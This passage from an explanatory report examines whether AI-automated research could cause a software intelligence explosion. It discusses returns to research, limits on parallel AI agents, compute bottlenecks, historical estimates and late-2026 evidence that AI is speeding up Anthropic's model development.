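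On the way there, r can change. At Tadepalli's baseline values, the human-only share eventually shrinks so fast that people have time to help with automated tasks too, and research output becomes the sum of human and AI labour. From then on, r rises as AI labour outgrows human labour. It is 0.53 when the two are equal and 0.97 when AI supplies ten times as much, passes one at about 14 times, and levels off at 1.07. This rise comes from automation, so it ends once AI does nearly all of the research.

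#### What recent progress implies

Tadepalli estimates each return by comparing a rate of progress with the growth of research effort. He puts growth in efficiency on a fixed task at about 2.5-fold a year, and growth in staff at leading AI developers at about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure by the logarithm of the second gives the efficiency return of 1.07.

For capability, he starts from METR's finding that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and counts only the part due to software. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before, based on how long people took to complete 96 of METR's test tasks. The resulting capability return is 3.45, which means that each doubling of cumulative research raises the limit that human-only tasks impose by a factor of about 11.

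Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges that span the published evidence.

| | Baseline | Median simulation | 95% interval | Simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

The median capability return is well below the baseline because the ranges for several inputs extend further in the unfavourable direction. An explosion occurs in the 49% of simulations where both returns exceed one. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on data too noisy to support a precise figure.

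The efficiency return is the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Tadepalli averages four estimates of this rate, giving the most weight to one based on the cost of running models. The highest estimate alone would give an efficiency return of about 1.4, and the lowest about 0.1. The lowest counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale of training.

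The baseline capability return of 3.45 is uncertain. It depends on an estimate of how much work each doubling automates, which relies on 15 tasks that took people between four and 18.5 hours. Fitting the same curve to tasks of an hour or more would cut the return to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, as did many of the problems in Cunningham and Shetty's examples of agents beating people. If research tasks without these features take longer to automate, capability could be the bottleneck.

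#### Constant by assumption

Tadepalli assumes that the elasticities η and μ stay the same however advanced AI becomes, so his estimates can't show whether returns rise with capability. An efficiency return of 1.07 measured over recent years could be rising or falling.

The model also defines capability by what people can do, so an AI that chooses research directions better than any person ever has counts as more efficient at that task, not more capable. Within a single task in the model, enough mediocre work can still replace brilliant work. Tadepalli rejects this assumption for research as a whole but considers it more plausible for one task. He acknowledges that the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste.

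The model can represent ideas that people could never find only through η. If superhuman judgement made each improvement in technology raise research output by more than the last, η would rise, and r would rise with it until capability became the bottleneck. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it doesn't show how much AI researchers could achieve through better judgement without running more experiments.

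### Where greater intelligence stops helping

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) reaches a more pessimistic result about intelligence itself. He too treats research as a set of tasks, some for people and some for machines. A 1% gain in machine intelligence at the tasks machines already do speeds up progress by 1% multiplied by the machines' share of research spending, so by at most 1%. That share falls as machines improve, because their tasks become cheaper and more of the budget goes to people.

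Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in the United States, so Jones often uses a machine share of one-third. He also assumes bottlenecks slightly stronger than Tadepalli's, equivalent to a σ of 0.5. The table applies his formula to a fixed research budget.

| Machine intelligence | Speed of progress | Effect of a further 1% gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 1 | 0.33% |
| 10 times | 1.68 | 0.14% |
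| 100 times | 2.04 | 0.05% |
| 1,000 times | 2.18 | 0.02% |
| Unlimited | 2.25 | None |

Davidson's model assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the speed of research by the same factor. In Jones's model, however, even unlimited intelligence makes progress only 2.25 times as fast. The limit falls to 1.44 times if AI improves just half of the machine tasks and leaves microscopes and laboratory buildings unchanged.

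Having machines take over more tasks speeds up progress far more than making them more intelligent. With unlimited intelligence, progress becomes 4 times as fast if machines take over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, and 225 times as fast if they take over nine-tenths. To make progress ten times as fast, machines must take over about half of the tasks, however intelligent they are. If they take over 80%, they need to become only about ten times as productive to reach that speed.

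Jones supports his assumption about bottlenecks with an estimate from his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. The study covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found strong bottlenecks in the typical one, though it compared members of research teams, not machines. He also points to past improvements in tools. A computer can finish in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't advanced nearly that fast.

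But calculation is only a small part of economics, and the example doesn't show what would happen if machines improved at everything. Jones allows that superintelligence could speed up progress enormously in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design. If AI research is like software design, greater intelligence could keep helping for a long time. If it depends heavily on experiments that take compute and time, the pattern in the table would apply, and ε would fall as AI became smarter.

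In Jones's model, a 1% gain in machine intelligence speeds up progress by at most 1%, and reaches that limit when machines do everything. ε can still exceed one, because it measures how much AI productivity rises with better software, while Jones measures intelligence by how much work machines get done. If a 1% improvement in software made AI 2% more productive, ε would be 2, and it would rise if later 1% improvements raised productivity by more. The reader's argument to Davidson could therefore still hold in a fully automated field, but Jones's model gives no reason to expect that it does.

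François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI can do, has suggested a limit that would apply even without bottlenecks. Asia Times reports his conjecture that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound, so that improving it is like "making the ball rounder", which achieves little once the ball is nearly round. Such a bound would make ε fall as AI approached it, but the conjecture doesn't establish how close people or current AI systems are. Even with such a bound, someone who understood the entire internet, as in the reader's example, could find new ideas by knowing more than anyone else, without being better at learning from each fact.

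## Whether better AI lets more researchers work in parallel

More capable AI could also raise r through the parallel-work exponent, λ, if AI researchers working in parallel wasted less effort than people do. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can make at least twice as many goods, because the new half can copy the old one. The economist Phil Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling the inputs to research doesn't guarantee twice the output. For example, two teams that write the same algorithm contribute no more than one team would.

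Suppose a field has 100 equally promising experiments and each researcher picks one at random. Ten researchers run nine or ten different experiments, 100 run about 63, and 200 run about 87. Going from 10 researchers to 20 nearly doubles the number of different experiments, but going from 100 to 200 adds only 37%. A coordinator could prevent duplication by assigning the experiments, but there would be none left for a 101st researcher.

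Other losses come from steps that have to wait for earlier results. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which studies how much human effort AI-assisted work still needs, builds on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which the share of a job that must happen in sequence limits how much extra workers can speed it up. If that share is a tenth, ten researchers finish 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred finish 9.2 times as fast, and no number of researchers can finish more than ten times as fast. Coordination also takes effort. Under Brooks's law, a rule about software projects, the burden of communication grows with the square of the team's size.

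In these examples, λ falls as the team grows. If a tenth of the work must be done in sequence, λ is 0.9 for a single researcher, 0.47 for ten and 0.08 for a hundred. Most takeoff models instead use one value at every scale. A constant λ of 0.6 means that every tenfold increase in researchers makes progress four times as fast, so a millionfold increase would produce a year of progress in about two hours. Trammell finds such extrapolation implausible. He argues that a robot factory could hire any number of today's engineers and still not double its productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to identify, build and test each improvement, probably over several rounds.

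### Where the values come from

Davidson and Houlden at Forethought write that they know of no good evidence for their λ of 0.6. Their simulations draw the product of λ and the weight on research labour from a range of 0.15 to 0.6. If the weight stays at 0.5, λ ranges from 0.3 to 1.2.

In their calculation of the effects of full automation, 30 times as many researchers make software progress 2.8 times as fast, while researchers who think 30 times as fast make it 5.5 times as fast, because λ doesn't reduce the gains from speed. However, faster thinking doesn't shorten the training runs that researchers have to wait for.

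*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 for technology across the whole economy, and its figures show why λ is so hard to measure. When technology grows at a steady rate, the law of motion requires that

λ × growth of research = β × growth of technology

With research growing at 4% a year and technology at 1.25%, a λ of 0.75 gives a β of 2.4. A λ of 1 fits the same history with a β of 3.2. The ratio λ/β is about 0.31 in both cases, so we can estimate the ratio from steady growth, but not λ itself.

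Davidson and Houlden reason in the same way when they draw r and the product containing λ independently. Their best evidence concerns r, so when a simulation draws a higher λ, β implicitly rises too and r doesn't change. Uncertainty about λ therefore affects how abruptly software accelerates in their model, but not whether it does. If λ rose after automation, nothing would raise β to match, so r would rise too. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by letting λ vary, but they don't estimate how it would change.

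The historical evidence comes from human researchers, and AI copies could work in parallel better or worse than they do. Trammell expects copies to be easier to coordinate, because new ones can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. But they also share biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. AI teams are now much less varied than human ones, though developers could eventually make them more varied. Even a perfect measurement of human teams would cover only thousands of researchers, so it might not apply to an automated developer that could have millions.

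### A limit that rises with technology

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, replaces the unlimited power law with a ceiling. In his model, effective research input is the smaller of raw input (researchers and the resources they use) and parallelization technology, his term for whatever lets researchers divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. His example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let one project use more compute at once. Beyond the ceiling, extra researchers add nothing until the technology improves.

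Raw input grows in proportion to S^ε, as before. Suppose the ceiling grows in proportion to S^κ (kappa). While raw input is below the ceiling, the usual equations hold. Once the ceiling limits research, κ takes the place of ε:

r = λκ / β

Trammell distinguishes three cases. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research input, the conventional result still holds. If it rises more slowly than research input but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. In the law of motion, the boundary between the last two cases is the research needed to keep the growth rate steady, which rises in proportion to S^(β/λ).

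The table illustrates the cases using λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and ε = 1, which would give r = 1.2 without a ceiling. Research input starts equal to the ceiling, and the first doubling takes 100 days.

| Case | Condition | Growth of the ceiling per doubling of software | r | 10th doubling | 20th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual explosion | κ ≥ ε | 2 times | 1.2 | 54 days | 27 days |
| Slower explosion | β/λ < κ < ε | 1.87 times | 1.08 | 78 days | 59 days |
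| Exponential growth | κ = β/λ | 1.78 times | 1 | 100 days | 100 days |

The outcome is therefore sensitive to small differences in how fast the ceiling rises. If the ceiling rose only 1.41-fold per doubling, r would be 0.6 and the tenth doubling would take 348 days. Raising it more than 2-fold per doubling would bring no further benefit, because research input would then be the constraint. In this model, better coordination can stop r from falling but can't lift it above its value in the conventional equations.

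The ceiling may also be too high to matter. In the exponential case, research input grows by about 12% relative to the ceiling with each doubling of software. If the ceiling started ten times higher than research input, research input would reach it after about 20 doublings. If it started a thousand times higher, reaching it would take about 60 doublings, but Davidson and Houlden's central case has only about 44 before software reaches its own limit.

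Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them. Automation could change that suddenly. If the limit on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel is a thousand times today's number, going from thousands of human researchers to the millions of AI ones that Chan and colleagues expect would reach it at once. But replacing people with AI could also raise the limit at once, and Trammell thinks this one-time increase could be large. If research input grows by a larger factor than the limit does, an r estimated from human research could be too high from the first day of full automation.

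One reply is that better software can make each AI researcher more capable instead of adding more researchers. Davidson and Houlden estimate that only a quarter of the gain from more efficient training comes from copies that take less compute to run, and the rest comes from more capable copies. If a more capable AI can do the work of several others without having to coordinate with them, the limit on coordination would not apply to most of the growth in research input. Trammell accepts that gains in intelligence could separately speed up research. Even with those gains, some experiments would still take time.

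### What teams of agents have achieved

The most direct way to measure λ is to give teams of different sizes the same goal and see how long each takes. If λ is constant, a team with twice as many agents finishes 2^λ times as fast. Comparing scores after a fixed time is less informative because the larger team reaches the harder improvements sooner, so the scores depend on both λ and β.

*AutoScientists* (2026) projects that teams of two, four and nine AI agents running scientific experiments would need about 26, 10 and 8 rounds of work to reach results of similar quality. *Agensh* (2026) tested larger teams on rebuilding existing software. On Pandoc, a document converter, teams of 8, 32 and 128 agents first passed 30% of the tests at the 90-, 60- and 30-minute checkpoints. The table converts these times into values of λ.

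| Experiment | Increase in agents | Speed-up | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoScientists* | 2 to 4 | 2.6 times | 1.4 |
| *AutoScientists* | 4 to 9 | 1.25 times | 0.3 |
| *Agensh* | 8 to 32 | 1.5 times | 0.3 |
| *Agensh* | 32 to 128 | 2 times | 0.5 |

The values are too scattered to support a single λ. The *AutoScientists* figures are rounded projections, and the *Agensh* times are precise only to the nearest checkpoint. Rebuilding Pandoc is also easier to divide than research, since the goal is known and the program has many separate parts. Even so, adding agents helped less at the largest team sizes. After six hours, one agent passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents passed 51%, and 1,024 agents passed 55%.

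*AIRA_2* (2026) fits an equation to the performance of AI research agents. In this equation, performance depends on the logarithm of the number of agents and levels off at 100%. With large teams, going from 100 agents to 1,000 adds no more to the underlying quantity than going from 10 to 100. This would mean that λ falls steadily towards zero as teams grow. But the equation was chosen to have diminishing returns and a maximum score, so a good fit is weak evidence about teams much larger than the ones tested.

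Some of the evidence closest to AI research is even less encouraging. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel beat a single agent on three of four tasks, by 21% on one. On the fourth, which used an automated-research setup for training a small language model, the extra agents brought no gain.

Much larger teams exist, but we can learn little about λ from them. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested teams of up to a hundred agents on 24-hour tasks for its Claude Opus 5.5 system card, and that larger teams scored higher, with diminishing returns. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from a group of about ten thousand agents working at once. But OpenAI didn't try the problem with a single agent, and its researchers moved agents between problems and passed insights from group to group, so we can't tell from the result what the extra agents added.

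A larger group can sometimes produce more per person. *Avalon-M1* cites research in which a city's patent output rises with its population to the power of about 1.15, so a city twice as large produces about 2.2 times as many patents. However, this may be because larger cities attract more inventive people, and a developer can't attract better copies of its model by running more of them.

### What could raise λ, and what could not

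A coordination tool raises λ only if it helps large teams proportionally more than small ones. To raise λ from 0.6 to 0.7, it would have to make each tenfold increase in researchers speed up progress fivefold instead of fourfold.

Shared memory seems an obvious way to let more AI researchers work in parallel, because an agent with a record of what the others have tried won't repeat it. Davidson and Houlden suggest that AI copies could also share their internal activations directly instead of communicating in words. They guess that better coordination could be worth a 3- to 10-fold gain, but they count this gain towards how far software can improve and don't change λ.

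Sharing can also make agents think alike. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared several ways of organising AI agents that were trying to make chip-level programs run faster. Agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles produced programs with running times 1.9% to 27.5% lower than those from independent agents, and 1.3% to 33.9% lower than those from agents that shared experience but had no specialised roles. These ranges imply that sharing alone did worse than not sharing in at least one comparison. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, agents stopped making much progress even when they communicated, but on one task a team that periodically discarded its working sessions finished 15% ahead of independent agents.

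A better division of work therefore looks more promising than shared memory alone. More capable AI might divide up a project better and find more directions worth pursuing. *AutoScientists* lists duplicate proposals, rediscovered dead ends and idle queues as signs that a team is too large. If newer models could run larger teams before these signs appeared, the limit on useful parallel work would be rising. It would also have to keep up with the number of researchers.

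Extra experimental equipment can also make larger teams useful. In *ENPIRE* (2026), AI agents developed control programs for robots and copied successful methods from each other. Adding agents greatly shortened the search, but each new agent came with its own robot. With compute fixed, adding AI researchers adds no equipment and leaves each with less compute for experiments.

However well researchers coordinate, they can't have an experiment's result before it finishes. They also can't avoid the wait by trying everything at once. Trammell calculates that a model with 10 trillion parameters, even if each were a single bit, would have more possible settings than anyone could physically store. In a related argument about computation, *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) claims that some problems need a long series of steps that extra processors can't replace.

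Researchers can sometimes shorten the steps. An accurate enough simulator would let the robot factory test many changes at once, and faster chips would shorten each training run, although new chips aren't possible in a model with fixed hardware. In one version of Davidson and Houlden's model, developers use some software gains to make training faster. Each time the pace of progress doubles, training must take half as long, which uses up one doubling of software. If the pace would otherwise double after five doublings of software, it now doubles after six. Progress still accelerates, though more slowly, but only because the model lets training time keep halving. If some part of each run can't be shortened, that part eventually limits the pace of progress, however well the researchers work together.

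Trammell proposes an experiment that could begin to measure the limit. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. They would then improve the agents' coordination tools and see how far that point moved. Repeating the test with successive generations of AI would show whether the point also moves as the AI becomes more capable.

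## What the data say about returns over time

Measuring λ, β and ε one at a time is difficult, so most researchers use a shortcut. They divide the growth rate of software over some period by the growth rate of research input:

r = growth rate of software / growth rate of research input

If research input doubles every year and software quadruples, software doubles twice for each doubling of research, and r is 2.

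The shortcut assumes that r is constant. Cunningham and colleagues derive it from the law of motion, which implies that

rate at which software growth speeds up = λ × growth rate of research − β × growth rate of software

When software improves at a steady pace, the left side is zero and the ratio of the two growth rates equals λ/β, which is r if ε is one. The ratio is below λ/β when progress is speeding up and above it when progress is slowing. The method also treats λ and β as fixed for the whole period, so it gives a single estimate even if returns changed during that time.

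### Estimates for software and the wider economy

The most detailed data come from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers measure how much each update improves its play. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) converts those gains into the extra computing time that would have improved play by the same amount. It measures research input by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes, and it estimates r at 0.83.

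Most other software has no record like the one for chess. For computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), linear programming and programs that solve logic problems, Epoch AI had only an average rate of progress, which it compared with the number of people publishing in the field. The median estimate of returns was above one in all four fields, but the wide ranges also included values below one. Epoch AI puts more weight on the chess result because the chess data are better.

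Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill extended these estimates to language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a November 2025 post in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* collection. They measured research input first by the number of published papers, and then by OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software improved about threefold a year, so r is just under one by this measure.

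| Field | r | Range | Research input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | about 0.54 to 1.12 (95%) | Tests of proposed changes |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 (90%) | Published papers |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 (90%) | Published papers |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 0.96 | None given | OpenAI's staff and compute |
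| US economy (Bloom and colleagues) | 0.32 | 0.25 in Epoch AI's replication | Research effort across the economy |

The last row comes from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At an r of 0.32, doubling cumulative research raises the productivity of the whole economy by about 25%, while at 1.89 it would make language-model software 3.7 times as efficient. The paper found that steady progress takes ever more research in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so β is positive in all of them. But r can still be high when β is positive, as in computing hardware, where ideas have also become harder to find and Davidson's estimates of r were about 5 and 7.

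The two rows for language models show that estimates of r depend heavily on how research input is measured. Counting papers on language misses research from other fields. For example, today's language models use a type of network connection that researchers developed for computer vision. Counting one company's staff and compute misses what it learns from universities, where research has probably grown more slowly. Including universities would lower the growth rate of research input and raise r.

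Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light, but gave up because they couldn't construct a measure of research that covered electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, all of which had contributed. Erdil and colleagues suggest that any measure of research input should at least predict progress better than assuming research has no effect, but in many cases no available measure does.

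### How fast software improves

The numerator is no easier to measure. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Even if we knew that research input tripled every year, that interval would allow any r from about 0.3 to 3.8.

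Other researchers have since measured different parts of the software. The table includes estimates listed by Cunningham and colleagues, plus one from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The last column again assumes that research input triples every year.

| What the estimate covers | Improvement per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training at small scale | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
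| Initial training at frontier scale | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Initial training, averaged across scales | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All software, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All software, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |
| Catching up with a level of capability that others have reached | 16 to 60 times | 2.5 to 3.7 |

The catch-up figure comes from the cheapest models to reach each level of capability between 2023 and 2025. Matching a capability is easier than reaching it first, because the later developer knows it is possible and can study models that already have it. An automated developer at the frontier would have nobody to copy, so the first five rows are more relevant to a software intelligence explosion.

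Comparing estimates from different years could easily suggest a trend where none exists. The threefold figure for 2012 to 2023 covers initial training, while the tenfold figure from 2026 covers everything, including the fine-tuning that developers do afterwards. The difference between them therefore does not show that r doubled.

### Whether anyone has measured a change

None of these estimates lets r vary over time, and Cunningham and colleagues list measuring the return to research when growth isn't steady as future work. The data therefore can't confirm that r is constant, as most takeoff models assume, or that it falls the way Davidson and Houlden assume.

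Even the chess data are probably too imprecise to detect a modest change in r. The estimate of 0.83 has a standard error of 0.15. If the record were split into two equally informative halves, the standard error would be about 0.21 for each half and about 0.30 for the difference between them. A rise in r from 0.8 to 1.3 would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance, even though it would cross the threshold. The record also contains a large jump in 2020, when Stockfish's developers adopted neural networks. One such jump isn't enough to tell a one-time gain from the start of a period with better returns.

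A sudden change in the growth of research input can also look like a trend in returns. Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.5 and ε is one, so that r is 1.2, and research input has been tripling every year but then starts to grow tenfold a year. Software growth doesn't adjust at once, so its ratio to input growth drops to 0.57. The ratio rises to 0.94 after a year and 1.12 after two. Someone who began measuring just after the change would report that returns had nearly doubled in two years, even though r was 1.2 throughout.

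Recent AI progress has not been steady. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits straight and curved trends to four measures of capability and checks which trends best predict later results. Three of the four show strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If software progress also sped up, a ratio calculated for these years understates λ/β.

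To establish a convincing trend in returns, researchers would need to measure research input and software efficiency separately in several periods, using the same definitions. Research input would also have to vary for reasons unrelated to progress. Otherwise, the two series rise together and many combinations of λ and β fit equally well. Such variation is rare at AI companies, because they hire more people and buy more chips when research is going well.

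Ho and Whitfill conclude that more statistical work on the existing data would add little and that experiments would add more. A company could assign compute budgets to its researchers at random and compare what they discover. It could also test whether methods found in small training runs still help in large ones, and measure how much apparent software progress comes from better data. Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle the question, partly because testing a method at frontier scale takes a frontier company's compute.

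An experiment could also isolate one of the two links that make up ε, the effect of AI capability on research. A company could give some researchers an older AI model and others a newer one, then compare their output. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether that link was getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues propose such trials, along with a cheaper option in which managers estimate how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

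### Whether larger compute opens new ideas

Software has improved while compute has grown enormously, and part of the improvement may have depended on that growth. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the efficiency of initial training improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for frontier models. Cunningham and colleagues, who report these figures, regard it as settled that progress has favoured large scales.

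They illustrate the consequences with an extreme case:

capability = the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 while T stays at 100 leaves capability at 10,000, because the training runs are too small to benefit from the better algorithms. Raising both to 1,000 increases capability a hundredfold. Under these assumptions, a company that automated its research but had a fixed stock of chips might discover excellent algorithms and be unable to use them.

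The evidence on individual discoveries is similar. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Epoch AI adds that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms.

If larger compute opens up new ideas, growth in compute has kept β lower than it would otherwise have been. Davidson and Houlden removed this effect when they cut r from 3 to 1.7. Using the small-scale rate of progress instead of the frontier rate makes a proportionally similar cut, from 0.8 to 0.4 in the table of improvement rates.

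However, researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they expected their compute to keep growing. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have good reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs, as university researchers already do. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think rapid self-improvement may still be feasible on fixed compute. The past rate of small-scale progress would then understate how fast it could be, because few frontier researchers were working on it.

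#### Whether labour can replace compute

Fixed compute also limits the number of experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. If AI replaces the researchers while compute for experiments stays constant, a 1% increase in AI labour raises research input by about a third of a percent, so ε is about one-third. This cuts the language model estimate from 1.89 to 0.63 and the computer vision estimate from 1.26 to 0.42.

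The reduction assumes that each extra 1% of labour always raises research output by the same percentage. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to test that assumption using changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Labour and compute are easy to substitute if companies buy far more compute per researcher when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, and complementary if companies keep roughly the same mix.

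Whether compute and labour appear to be substitutes or complements depends on how research compute is measured. They look like substitutes when the measure is total compute. But experiments near the frontier need more compute as frontier models grow, so the same chips can run fewer of them. Once the estimate accounts for this, compute and labour look like very strong complements. If they are substitutes, ε would rise as AI labour became abundant, and r would rise with it, but if they are very strong complements, ε would fall towards zero.

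*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that under a milder shortage, with ρ (the substitution parameter from Davidson's 2023 model) at −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress at most about 30-fold. It also cites Epoch AI's remark that nobody has a good estimate of ρ. One argument against very strong complementarity is that the ratio of researchers to compute has already changed by orders of magnitude, and neither has yet become a hard limit. The argument is weaker if the scarce input is frontier-sized experiments, whose number has changed much less.

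### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues take a different approach to r and ask how much AI models have to improve research for progress to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

The calculation has three steps:

1. Both software efficiency and research input have roughly tripled each year, so the return to research, λ/β, is about one.
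2. A 1% gain in training efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, going by how scores rise with training compute. One extra point therefore takes about 15% better software.
3. With a return to research of one, software that is 15% better needs 15% more research to keep improving at the same rate. A one-point gain must therefore make research at least 15% more productive.

The paper compares two models to see whether AI meets this condition. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released with Anthropic's coding agent in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. In the notation used here, ε and r are both about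 0.6.

The recent figure could be much higher than the 9% average. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have added about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

Such a rise comes from automation, through the ε channel, so it would end once AI did all of the research. The survey can't show whether r would keep rising after that.

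The result also depends heavily on the return used in the first step. With the return of 0.83 from computer chess, the threshold would be about 19% per point. With Ho and Whitfill's 1.89, it would be about 8%, and the same survey data would imply an r slightly above one.

#### Weak points in the 9%

The fourfold figure is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what question the staff were answering and how long they spent on it. METR (2026) raised similar objections to an earlier staff survey in its review of an Anthropic risk report. It cited the sample size, the framing and its own experience that people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold.

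A gain in researchers' productivity also raises research input by a smaller proportion. If salaries are a third of research costs and most of the rest goes on compute, making researchers four times as productive raises research input only about 1.6-fold. That is about 3% per index point, which would make r about 0.2.

The estimate of research input may also be out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out because they don't know how much companies spend on such agents. If the agents account for 5% of research spending and their use keeps growing at that pace, total research input grows about 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold. The return to research then falls from 1 to 0.73, and the threshold rises to about 21% per point. If the agents account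 for 10% of spending, the return falls to 0.57.

These lower figures might be temporary, because a burst of research input produces the same dip as in the earlier example. But if agents do a lot of work and find little, the lower return is real. In an experiment on the nanoGPT speedrun, Cunningham and other colleagues found that agents made cheap gains at first but nearly stopped improving after a few thousand dollars of spending. They estimate that human work costs about $2,500 per 1% reduction in training time, and its returns diminish much more slowly.

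### Evidence from late 2026

Developers' reports leave little doubt that AI is doing more of the research than it did a year earlier. Besides the rise that Chan and colleagues cite, Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Neither figure measures how much faster AI improved.

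METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

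The main evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it considers this number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

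Anthropic's earlier figures were lower. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, reports that the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and later 1.7-fold with Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The post concedes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that Mythos brought a one-time jump in capability and that progress otherwise followed its old trend.

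The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. It also notes that its index covers tasks whose results are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI-assisted research to help most with such tasks.

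#### What a doubling implies about r

If the doubling is real, the pace of software progress must have more than doubled. Cunningham and colleagues cite annual growth of four- to fivefold in training compute and about threefold in software efficiency. If Anthropic followed those trends, compute supplied a little over half of its earlier capability gains. Compute's contribution didn't accelerate, so software would have had to improve about three times as fast as before to raise the overall pace 1.9-fold.

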